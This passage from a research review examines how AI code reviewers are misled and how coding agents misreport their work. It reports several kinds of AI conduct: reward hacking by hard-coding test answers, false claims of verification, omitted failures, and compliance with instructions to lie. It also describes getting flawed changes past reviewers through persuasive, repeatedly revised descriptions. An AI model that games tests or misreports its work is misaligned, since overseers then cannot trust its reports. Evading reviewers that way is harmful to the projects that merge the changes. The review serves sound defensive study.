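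The GPT model scored between 77% and 83% without any note. On the test-writing task, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note said the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia. Its accuracy rose to 84.4% with the note about tone, but the researchers tested these notes only with the right answer listed first, so the rise could come from the same bias towards the first answer that Qwen2.5-Coder showed.

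### A biased judge can still be useful

The two Qwen models show the difference between a judge that a note can sway and one that is useless. Qwen2.5-Coder averages close to 50% with or without a note, so its choices say almost nothing about the code. Qwen3-4B also leans towards whichever answer the note favours, but it still averages around 70%. A team could cancel much of the bias by running each pair in both orders and accepting only verdicts that agree. (A general-purpose Qwen configuration, presumably this one, gave a verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time, so the averages may leave out many pairs.)

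The same is true of judges that review one program at a time. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are sound and GPT-4o reviews them with the acceptance rates it had for Python. Without the comment "correct code", it approves about 68 sound changes and 7 unsound ones, so an approval raises the probability that a change is sound from 80% to 90%. If every change carries the comment, it approves about 74 sound changes and 10 unsound ones, and an approval raises that probability to 88%. Its approval is still informative, but three more unsound changes get through.

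Judges can also be too strict, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls overcorrection. GPT-4o-mini let through few wrong Python programs but rejected more than half of the correct ones. A team whose reviewer does that may soon stop reading its objections.

### What newer models do

The tests of newer models mostly concern security flaws, not shortcuts. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and added comments such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. None of the eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, became significantly worse at finding the flaws. Without the comments, the commercial models found 89–96% of the flaws and the open ones found 53–72%. This is good evidence that a bare claim of safety in a comment no longer reliably misleads AI reviewers.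 Such comments can still work, however, and *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points out that the same results include 28 cases in which a comment led a model to miss a flaw.

Information outside the code had a larger effect. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models identical code with reassuring or alarming context. Task wording had the largest average effect on verdicts (33.2%), followed by an earlier verdict on the code (23.5%) and the author's reputation (18.4%). The context changed how readily the models called code vulnerable but didn't make them better at telling flawed from safe code. Models often switched to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which may have left the models less room to reason.

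*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift. The study gave models 247 files with known security flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed such flaws. One prompt was neutral, and another said the file did not have the flaw in question.

| Judge | Flawed files flagged: neutral → told safe | Fixed files flagged: neutral → told safe |
|---|---|---|
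| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

With the neutral prompt, all three models flagged nearly every file, so their high detection rates mean little. Some flags on fixed files, especially Opus 4.5's, pointed to other, real bugs. The researchers also checked whether each flag on a flawed file named the right flaw. Under the neutral prompt, 54.0% of Opus 4.5's flags did, so it named the right flaw in about 52% of the flawed files. After the false assurance, it did so in about 55%. Sonnet 4.5's share rose from about 41% to 44%. The assurance mainly stopped these two models from raising wrong objections, but it made GPT-4o-mini stop objecting almost entirely.

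The same team then tested two review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 changes that brought back old security flaws. Across 264 trials, simple claims of expertise or correctness changed one rejection to an approval, which didn't recur in five reruns. Claude Code flagged one such claim as suspicious, commenting that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

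Detailed arguments were much better than boasts at getting flawed changes approved. With a bare description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes. When a language model wrote a convincing case for each change, they approved 15 on the first attempt and 32 after repeated revisions in response to the reviews. Ordinary coding agents write the same kind of specific, well-argued description, though they aren't trying to hide a flaw.

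### Removing comments and hiding the description

There is only weak evidence that removing comments before the judge reads the code helps. In Thornton's tests, it made the weaker models worse at finding flaws, apparently because the comments also helped them understand the code. The best method was to give the models the findings of static analysis, which checks code for known patterns without running it. This raised detection to 96.9%. However, he had already confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw in the set, so their findings would probably help less with a fault like the one in `parse_duration`.

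An alternative is to keep the comments but treat them as claims to check. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* recommends treating text in the code as data and never as an instruction. Telling the model this in the prompt may not be enough, since Shahriar and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the surrounding context didn't stop deliberate attempts to mislead them.

There is direct evidence that hiding a change's description helps, although it comes from changes designed to deceive. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed only the descriptions from the persuasive changes that the tools had approved. Claude Code then rejected 12 of 17, and CodeRabbit rejected 4 of 15. When the researchers also removed the commit messages and comments, the tools rejected every remaining change that they had previously rejected when it had a bare description.

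A judge that never sees the agent's description of a change can't detect that it is false, and the tools did sometimes reject a change because its stated purpose contradicted the code. A sensible compromise would be to give the judge the developer's request and the diff, record its verdict, and only then show it the description. Without the request, the judge would have no way to determine that `parse_duration` should raise an error for "soon". None of these studies tested this order, so the suggestion rests on reasoning.

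### Requiring an input that fails

A team can also require the judge to back up each objection with an input on which the code gives the wrong result. For `parse_duration`, the judge would name "2h15m", and anyone could run the function and see that it returns 0 instead of 8100, regardless of any comments or description.

The closest evidence comes from Moon and colleagues, who had Gemini write test cases and then judge the code by working through them. The average shift caused by the six alterations fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Overall accuracy also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. But Gemini predicted the test results by reading the code instead of running the tests, so the comments and names could still mislead it.

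Running the input should help most with false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 181 of the 240 flags they examined on fixed files were false alarms. In 39% of those, the judge was wrong about what the code does. Opus 4.5, for example, flagged a number overflow that could not happen. A judge that had to produce a failing input would have found it hard to support such a claim.

The requirement has limits. Some faults appear only when two operations coincide, so one input won't reliably reproduce them. The judge can also be wrong about the correct output, so someone has to check its expected value against the request. The code may still be wrong even if the judge finds no failing input, so the requirement is better suited to checking rejections than approvals.

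### Whether author and judge share blind spots

A model family is a set of related models, usually from one developer, such as Claude or GPT. A judge from the same family as the author might prefer the author's work or overlook the same mistakes. Most of the research is about this preference, and little of it uses code.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to answers from their own model families. Higher scores aren't always a sign of bias, because a family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from real differences in quality.

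Other results suggest that the label matters more than the content. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate sets of requirements for stories, a task that removes differences in writing style. The judges showed no preference for their own selections when they didn't know who had made them, but they scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own, even falsely. In the code comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, however, telling the judge that the first answer came from its own model family had small and inconsistent effects. These results give some support to hiding the author's identity, which has no downside.

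So far, only reasoning supports using a judge from another model family to avoid shared blind spots. As with having someone else write the tests, a second judge helps only where it catches faults that the first one misses. Judges from different families probably share some blind spots but not all. But if a team can use only one judge, a strong one from the same family as the model that wrote the code may be better than a weak one from another.

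A team could test this on its own work by collecting faulty changes from two model families, A and B, and having a judge from each family review them all with the author hidden. If both judges miss 30% of A's faults and 20% of B's, A's faults are simply harder to spot. If each judge instead misses 30% of its own family's faults and 20% of the other's, the team has a good reason to have each family's changes reviewed by the other family's judge.

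## How an agent's account of its work departs from the diff

Reviewers often read an agent's description before its code, and a persuasive description can get a flawed change past an AI reviewer. The harm depends on how often the description is wrong and whether a reviewer can tell.

### Four ways an account can be wrong

An agent can claim a change that isn't in the diff. For example, it might write "adds tests for the login page" when no test file has changed. It can also fail to mention a change it made, such as replacing the library that stores passwords when the developer asked only for a small bug fix.

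Sometimes the agent mentions a real change but misdescribes what the code does, as when it said `parse_duration` fully supported combined durations. An agent can also claim a check it never ran, such as writing "tested on Windows" after a session entirely on Linux.

| Failure | What a reviewer needs to detect it |
|---|---|
| A claimed change is absent | The description and the diff |
| A change goes unmentioned | The description and the whole diff |
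| The description gets the behaviour wrong | The request, and a run or careful reading of the code |
| The agent never ran a check it claims | The log of the agent's commands |

A simple program can catch some changes that the agent claimed but didn't make, or made but didn't mention, by checking which files changed. Misdescribed behaviour is harder to catch because someone has to work out what the code does. The diff can't show whether the agent ran a test, because running one leaves no trace in the code.

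### When a false account is also dishonest

An agent's account is false if it doesn't match the work. To call it dishonest, we also need evidence that the agent had information contradicting the account at the time.

Suppose an agent writes "all tests pass" in a pull request when three of them fail. The pull request looks the same whether the agent was mistaken, careless or dishonest. It was mistaken if it misread the results, and careless, though not quite lying, if it never ran the tests. It was dishonest if it saw the failures, wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't fix them and then reported success.

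A log shows what results the agent received, and its written reasoning can show that it noticed them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes such a case. In one test, models had to analyse data with a few flawed values, using code that handled those values badly, for instance by counting broken measurements as 0. Models that failed had usually noticed the problem but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, while Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported a false number in the test.

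Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into short descriptions, and found cases where the model invented facts and internally represented them as fabrications. The records it examined came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The finding is therefore evidence that knowing fabrication happens, but it doesn't show how often.

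Another approach is to control what the agent knows. For the system card of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave models problems whose answers could leak through faulty access permissions, then checked whether the models reported the leak. Models that had seen leaked information nearly always admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. But when the instructions described using such information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention it in its final explanation. Anthropic concludes that models are less honest about actions labeled as cheating. Some models may also have had less to mention because they heeded the warning and didn't use the leaked answer they saw.

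### A verification that didn't happen

The Opus 4.8 card also describes a false claim of verification from everyday work at Anthropic. A researcher asked the model to build a viewer for recorded AI conversations. A note in the dataset attributed the replies to Claude Haiku 4.5. The researcher doubted this and asked Opus 4.8 to look up the original run.

Opus 4.8 gave the job to a subagent, a separate copy of Claude that works on part of a task. The subagent reported that it couldn't confirm the author from the run's identifier, and guessed Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 wrote in its reasoning that it would check the key facts itself, but it checked only some side details, not whether the subagent had identified the run. It told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had written the replies and added "I verified this myself". The researcher eventually asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that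 the original note was right.

The model's claim of verification was false, but it is less clear that it was dishonest. The model had received the subagent's warning and dropped it, which makes an innocent misreading less likely. But it had also run some checks and may have treated them as enough. The evidence best supports the reading that the model made the claim without grounds. Anthropic labels the case "fabrication", which it defines as inventing key details that the model never observed.

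Anthropic's staff picked this case and four others by hand from about 5,600 sessions, so the five cases can't be used to estimate how common such claims are. But this one shows how a claim of verification can make things worse. The researcher had a correct answer but some doubt about it, and the model replaced that answer with a wrong one it claimed to have verified.

### Counting mismatches in 23,247 pull requests

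In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) counted descriptions that didn't match their diffs, a problem they call message-code inconsistency. They used 23,247 pull requests by five agents, from popular public GitHub projects (those with more than 100 stars).

They couldn't read them all, so they gave each pull request a score from three simple comparisons:

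s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. File type measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, actually changed. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". A high score means a good fit, and the researchers flagged any pull request scoring below 0.61.

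Suppose an agent submits a bug fix with a description of reasonable length (0.8) and suitable wording (0.9). The description also mentions new tests and updated documentation, but the diff contains almost none of this (0.2). The score is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.59

and the pull request gets a flag. If the file-type score were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the total would be 0.63 and the same description would pass.

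The formula doesn't depend on what the code does. The description of `parse_duration` could score close to 1, because it is about the right length, uses the wording of a new feature and mentions tests that do appear in the diff. The score also doesn't help detect claims about checks the agent never ran.

By this measure, 406 of the 23,247 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. To test the score, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and judged whether each description matched its code. The score's precision was 0.742, which corresponds to 23 of the 31 flagged descriptions being misaligned. Its recall was 0.548, which corresponds to catching 23 of the 42 misaligned descriptions. Both ratios rest on small numbers.

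The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%. If 74.2% of the 406 flags are correct, about 301 are genuine cases. If those are 54.8% of all cases, the total is about 550, or 2.4%.

Even that may be too low. The researchers chose their 600 pull requests to cover the whole range of scores, and about 5% were flagged, three times the share in the full set. Such a sample tends to overstate recall. In the sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged descriptions (3.3%) were misaligned. Applying that rate to all 22,841 unflagged pull requests would add about 760 cases and bring the total to 4.6%. This figure may be too high, because the sample probably also had a larger share of borderline scores than the full set. The count treats partly misaligned descriptions as aligned.

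### What the mismatches were

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or clearly misaligned pull requests into eight types. The most common, at 45.4%, was the phantom change, where the description claims something the agent didn't implement. In 22.0% of cases the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. The researchers found many of these cases with their score, which is good at detecting missing files, so the true share of phantom changes may be lower.

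The agents differed widely:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, so the overall rate of 1.7% largely reflects Codex. Claude Code had only two flagged cases, too few for a useful rate. The kind of mismatch also varied by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while Cursor's most common problem was leaving changes out, at 52.8%.

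### The gap in acceptance

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others, so the acceptance rate was about 65% lower for flagged pull requests. Gong and colleagues write that it was "51.7%" lower, but that is the difference in percentage points.

Copilot accounts for much of the 52-point gap in acceptance rates between flagged and unflagged pull requests, so the gap is weak evidence that reviewers catch false descriptions and reject them. Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 flagged cases, and projects accepted only 8 of those. Without Copilot, the tables imply that projects accepted about 107 of 172 flagged pull requests, or 62%, compared with about 83% of the unflagged ones, which reduces the gap to about 20 points.

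Some of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have failed simply because they were unfinished or abandoned. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some descriptions covered work the agent never submitted. A project would reject an empty change whatever its description said, and reviewers are unlikely to mistake one for finished work.

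Flagged pull requests still did worse after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change. The descriptions may not have caused this, since an agent that writes a poor description may also have done poor work. It is also worrying that projects merged 62% of the flagged changes by agents other than Copilot. Some of those flags were wrong and some mismatches were harmless, but reviewers may have missed harmful ones.

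The flagged pull requests that projects merged took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but the difference is in how long pull requests stayed open, not how long anyone worked on them. The flagged ones received slightly fewer reviews and comments.

### How agents' descriptions compare with people's

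People write misleading descriptions too, so the rates for agents are easier to interpret alongside a human baseline. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared descriptions by agents and people. Both studies used the same collection of agents' pull requests, from December 2024 to July 2025, so neither covers current agents.

Pham and Ghaleb compared texts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity close to 1 means two texts have nearly the same meaning. To compare a commit message with code, they had another model write a message from the diff, then measured its similarity to the real message. They also had GPT-4o rate the commit messages. They used samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people.

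| Median | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message compared with the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's rating of commit messages (out of 10) | 4 | 2 |
| Description compared with commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Agents were better than people at describing single commits, but slightly worse at summarizing the whole pull request. Both differences are statistically significant. The results are evidence against the idea that agents' accounts are generally less faithful than people's.

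These figures don't measure how often either group makes a false claim. The last row compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so an agent that claims in both places to have added a test that doesn't exist will score well. Two texts can also be very similar but differ in a word that changes the meaning, as with "raises an error" and "returns an error". GPT-4o may favor text that resembles its own, a risk that Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge.

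They also cite earlier work that found invented content in about 20% of machine-written commit messages. That is much higher than Gong and colleagues' 1.7%, but the methods differ too much to tell from these figures whether agents have improved.

### Asking a model to summarise flawed work

Anthropic has a more direct test of whether a model discloses failures. The researchers give the model a record of a coding session that went partly wrong, presented as its own work. Some tests may fail, a requested feature may be missing, or the agent may have made a design decision without the developer's approval. A final message asks the model to summarise the work as a status report or a pull request description.

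The message includes no question about whether anything went wrong, and some versions even include praise ("Looks like you did a great job!"). The model fails if its summary leaves out the important problems.

| Model | Summaries that failed to raise the problems | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 27.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% | Digital Applied |
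| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | Anthropic |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the improvement fivefold, although the two figures imply a factor of more than seven. The other two figures are second-hand, from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites the card for Fable 5. The blog calls them rates of "dishonest" summaries, but the test doesn't establish dishonesty, because a model that overlooked a failing test would also leave it out of its summary.

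Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 in July and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September don't list this test, so the series stops there, but they do contain related evidence. In an automated audit with simulated conversations, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When an operator's instructions told it to say things it knew were false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood mostly harmless. Opus 5 stated answers confidently when it was unsure, in what Anthropic calls a surprising number of cases.

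### Does the test measure honesty about one's own work?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The summary test is meant to show whether an agent will admit the faults in its own work, but a low score may not establish this, for several reasons.

The model under test summarises a record of work that another model did. Because it didn't make the decisions it has to report, it may find the faults easier to see or to mention. An agent that has just spent three hours on a feature has written its own justifications along the way, and those may carry over into its summary. Anthropic acknowledges that the records didn't come from the model under test and are shorter than many of the sessions in which the problem occurs. It calls this whole group of tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations.

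The model might also recognise that it is in a test. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic saw more reasoning about how a grader would judge the output than with earlier models, and during testing the model mentioned more often that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour, but even a modest effect could matter here, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to mention every fault.

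The test also detects only whether a model leaves out a failure, not whether it claims a check it never made. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the table, but it was also the model that wrote "I verified this myself" about a fact it hadn't verified.

The same objections apply to the results of earlier Claude models, which did much worse on the test. The test never asks directly about problems, so a model has to raise them unprompted to pass. Anthropic believes that the gain is real and that the tests differ significantly from anything in the training data. The fall from 27.6% to 3.7% is good evidence that Opus 4.8 is more willing to mention faults it can see, but much weaker evidence that only 3.7% of its accounts of real work are misleading. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the model's summaries with the logs from sessions in which it did the work itself.

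### What developers complained about in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others used one on the command line, where agents tend to handle larger jobs. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second check removed nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

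An episode could belong to more than one category. These were the four most common:

| Problem | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |

The agent usually misreported its work by claiming success too early. It would say that a feature worked, and the developer would reply that it still failed. In other cases it said that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded when they hadn't. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by saying that it had met a requirement when the developer could see that it hadn't.

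The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or agents' claims. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 per 100 sessions, though some sessions had several. The number of false reports must be higher, because the study includes only those that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation.

The study also doesn't show how many of the reports were dishonest. In 48.17% of the misreporting episodes, the conversation didn't reveal the cause. An agent that says a button works may have tested the wrong page, assumed its fix was enough, or known the button was broken.

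Tang and colleagues report that developers objected less often per message over time, while misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. That share can grow even if agents don't misreport more often. For example, if objections fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share about misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, objections about misreporting would fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages. The rise in share is no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyze editor and command-line sessions separately. Part of the rise may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of objections.

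The conversations also suggest that developers can't rely on agents to correct themselves. Across all kinds of episodes, only 9.33% had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so unprompted. The true share of unprompted corrections may be somewhat higher, because when an agent corrects itself quickly, the developer has nothing to object to.

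### Giving agents a way to report a problem

Agents might be more likely to disclose a problem they know about if they have a place to report it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this in August with programming problems whose faulty tests either rejected valid solutions or contained wrong answers.

Gomez ran the experiment under four conditions. Agents received a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority, a written policy that prohibited editing the tests and hard-coding answers, both, or neither. Eight models each attempted nine problems five times under each condition, for 360 attempts per condition.

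| What the agent received | Attempts with reward hacking | Attempts with a report through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | no tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | no tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

A brief instruction against reward hacking in the prompt, without the tool or the policy, reduced the hacking rate only to 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the hacking that remained. Agents solved about as many problems as before, so they weren't just reporting a fault and giving up. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault.

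This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and o3 gamed impossible tasks much less when they could stop and flag the problem. The results also give some evidence of what agents know. In 44.3% of all 1,800 attempts, including those with the brief instruction, agents expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments. They mentioned a concern in the submitted solution in only 11.8%, although nothing prevented them from doing so.

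The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. The tool's instructions included the advice that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", which may explain some of the improvement. Gomez also left out six models that rarely hacked in a preliminary round. Nine problems are too few to show much about other kinds of faults. The reports concerned mistakes in someone else's tests, and an agent may be less likely to report that its own work is incomplete.

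Even when agents had the tool, they often didn't use it to report faults they had noticed. In the 720 attempts where it was available, the agent's reasoning or comments correctly identified the fault in the tests 275 times. Gomez's counts imply that the agent also reported the fault correctly through the tool in only about 80 of those 275 attempts. In the other 195 or so, it sometimes mentioned the fault in its solution instead.

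## Tests and code inspections that expose shortcuts

Agents often notice a fault without reporting it, so a reviewer needs checks that don't depend on the agent's account. Some run the code on inputs the agent didn't tailor it to. Others measure whether the tests catch faults, or search the diff for signs of shortcuts.

### Held-out tests

The agent can't see held-out tests while it works. The developer of `parse_duration` could have held back a test checking that "2h15m" gives 8100 and run it only after the agent submitted its change.

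Special-cased code typically passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, because a lookup table has no entry for an input the agent never saw. Hidden tests can also expose a stub if they check that the function did its job, for example by reading the settings file from disk after `save_settings` returns success.

A hidden test helps only if it checks something the visible tests don't. A test of "90s" would have passed, since the old pattern already handles single units. The benchmark *SpecBench* (2026) therefore uses visible tests that check each feature separately and held-out tests that combine the same features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking. But features can interfere with each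 other in more ways in a large program, so ordinary bugs may explain part of the growth.

Someone has to write hidden tests and store them where the agent can't read them. A hidden test also becomes less useful once a developer tells the agent that its code failed it, because the agent can then fit the code to that test on its next attempt.

### Held-out tests against an AI judge and a file monitor

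*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three ways of catching reward hacking. Its benchmark, first released in November 2025, gives agents easy opportunities to cheat on 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each one, the agent gets a folder with the problem, a solution template, some test cases and a script that runs them, and it can edit all four files. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

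The main comparison covers OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at these. On the other 145 problems, Claude Code did so three times, Codex once and Gemini never. Claude Code also submitted 30 "heuristic" solutions to those problems, such as code that works through small inputs properly but returns 0 for every large one. The researchers consider such solutions undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking.

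Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. The researchers then read them:

| What the solution turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Honest, but too slow | 3 |
| Honest, but missed an unusual case | 1 |

Four of the 14 alarms were false, and each of those four solutions failed only one held-out test. The held-out tests also missed some shortcuts. Three heuristic solutions passed every held-out test because the test cases were poorly spread, as did three of the nine hard-coded solutions to the faulty problems.

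The AI judge read the problem and the final code but not the tests. GPT-5, used as the judge, reviewed 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were reward hacks. It missed two of the hacks and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved a faulty test. Without seeing that test, the judge could not determine that the odd code was there to satisfy it.

The file monitor flagged any change to the test files. Only Gemini triggered it, deleting the test script in five or six runs (the paper gives both numbers) and editing it in one. Gemini's solution was correct every time, and the deletions were probably routine cleanup.

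Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge was highly effective and that held-out tests added little. But people checked only the flagged solutions and a sample of the rest, so a reward hack that escaped all three methods would usually count as honest. Contest programs are also short. The researchers note that when METR used GPT-5 as a judge on more complex tasks, the miss rate was the same (16.7%) but the false-alarm rate was higher (4.6% instead of 1%). Comments and descriptions can also sway a judge, but they have no effect on a held-out test. It makes sense to run the held-out tests first, since they take little compute, and have the judge read the solutions that pass.

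### Changed inputs near the visible ones

A reviewer who has no hidden tests can make some by altering the visible ones. Changing "1h30m" to "1h31m" should change the answer from 5400 to 5460, but the function returns 0. This is strong evidence of special-casing, because an accidental bug rarely breaks similar inputs while leaving one exact input working. An altered input can also expose the swallowed error. "45x" isn't a duration, so the function should raise an error, but it returns 0.

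Small changes to the visible test inputs can fail to expose a heuristic solution, because it may handle every input of about the same size. The reviewer should also try much larger, empty or malformed inputs.

This check takes a minute or two when a person can work out the right answer by hand. It is much harder with a program such as a weather simulation, because nobody knows the exact output in advance.

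### Property-based tests

A property-based test states a rule and lets a tool generate inputs that try to break it. This one uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
@given(hours=integers(0, 99), minutes=integers(0, 59))
def test_hours_and_minutes(hours, minutes):
    expected = hours * 3600 + minutes * 60
    assert parse_duration(f"{hours}h{minutes}m") == expected
```

The faulty function gets only two of the 6,000 possible inputs right: "1h30m", which is in its table, and "0h0m", for which 0 happens to be correct. The tool would find a failure almost at once. It would then look for a simpler one, such as "0h1m", to show the developer.

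Some tests can check a rule without anyone knowing the correct answer. For example, "2h15m" should give the same number as "2h" and "15m" added together. The faulty function breaks this rule, but a stub that always returns 0 would satisfy it, so a test like this needs to be paired with at least one that checks for an exact value. Another test could require an error for any text without a digit, which would expose the swallowed error.

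The best evidence for these tests comes from searches for bugs in existing software. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that works out rules from the code and documentation of Python modules and then tests them. On manual review, 56% of its bug reports were valid, so a developer who checked them all would waste time on more than four in ten. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on the team's ranking, 86% were valid.

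*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) extended the approach to programs such as compilers and databases. It found 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed, across ten programs. Most of the bugs it reported were wrong results, which a tool that only looks for crashes would miss. But a specialised tool that feeds random programs to compilers found 23 crashes, while the agent found 4, with no overlap. The agent also struggled with rules about behaviour that the program's output doesn't reveal.

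None of this measures how many shortcuts property-based tests would catch in agents' own changes. An agent that takes the rules for these tests from the code may also adopt the code's mistakes, so the rules should come from the developer's request.

Running property-based tests on a small function takes little time, and most of the effort goes into thinking of good rules. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining them with ordinary example tests. The study covered 16 small programming problems whose standard solutions had failed a larger set of tests.

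### Comparison with a reference or an earlier version

Testers can also run two versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which avoids working out answers by hand. Ordinary projects seldom have a reference solution, but they can nearly always use the version from before the change.

The new `parse_duration` should agree with the old one on every input the developer didn't ask to change. Suppose the old function had no catch-all block, so it stopped with an error on "soon", but the new one returns 0. Comparing their outputs exposes the swallowed error without anyone having to think of a test for it. It also catches a "fix" that works by removing a feature, as many of GenProg's patches did.

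Comparing new code with the old version can't show whether a new feature works, because the old version doesn't have it. Comparing the code with a reference solution can, but some differences are harmless. In one benchmark task, a program that monitors websites had to declare a site recovered after two successful checks. The reference solution reset its count of successes before reporting the recovery, so it reported 0, while all seven of the agents' submissions reported 2. The request didn't specify which count to report.

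The comparison itself is quick to automate. Sorting the differences takes longer, because someone has to decide which ones the request called for.

### Running the new tests on the old code

A test of new behaviour should fail on the old code. A reviewer can check this by applying only the agent's test changes to the old version of the project and running them. A new test that passes there is no evidence that the new feature works, although it may still catch later breakage in something that already worked. Of the developer's three tests, "45s" and "2h" pass on the old code and only "1h30m" should fail.

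*The Verification Horizon* describes a stricter version for training tasks. Each task's test script must fail on the faulty project and pass with the human fix, and an agent repairs any script that doesn't. The Qwen team adds that meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions.

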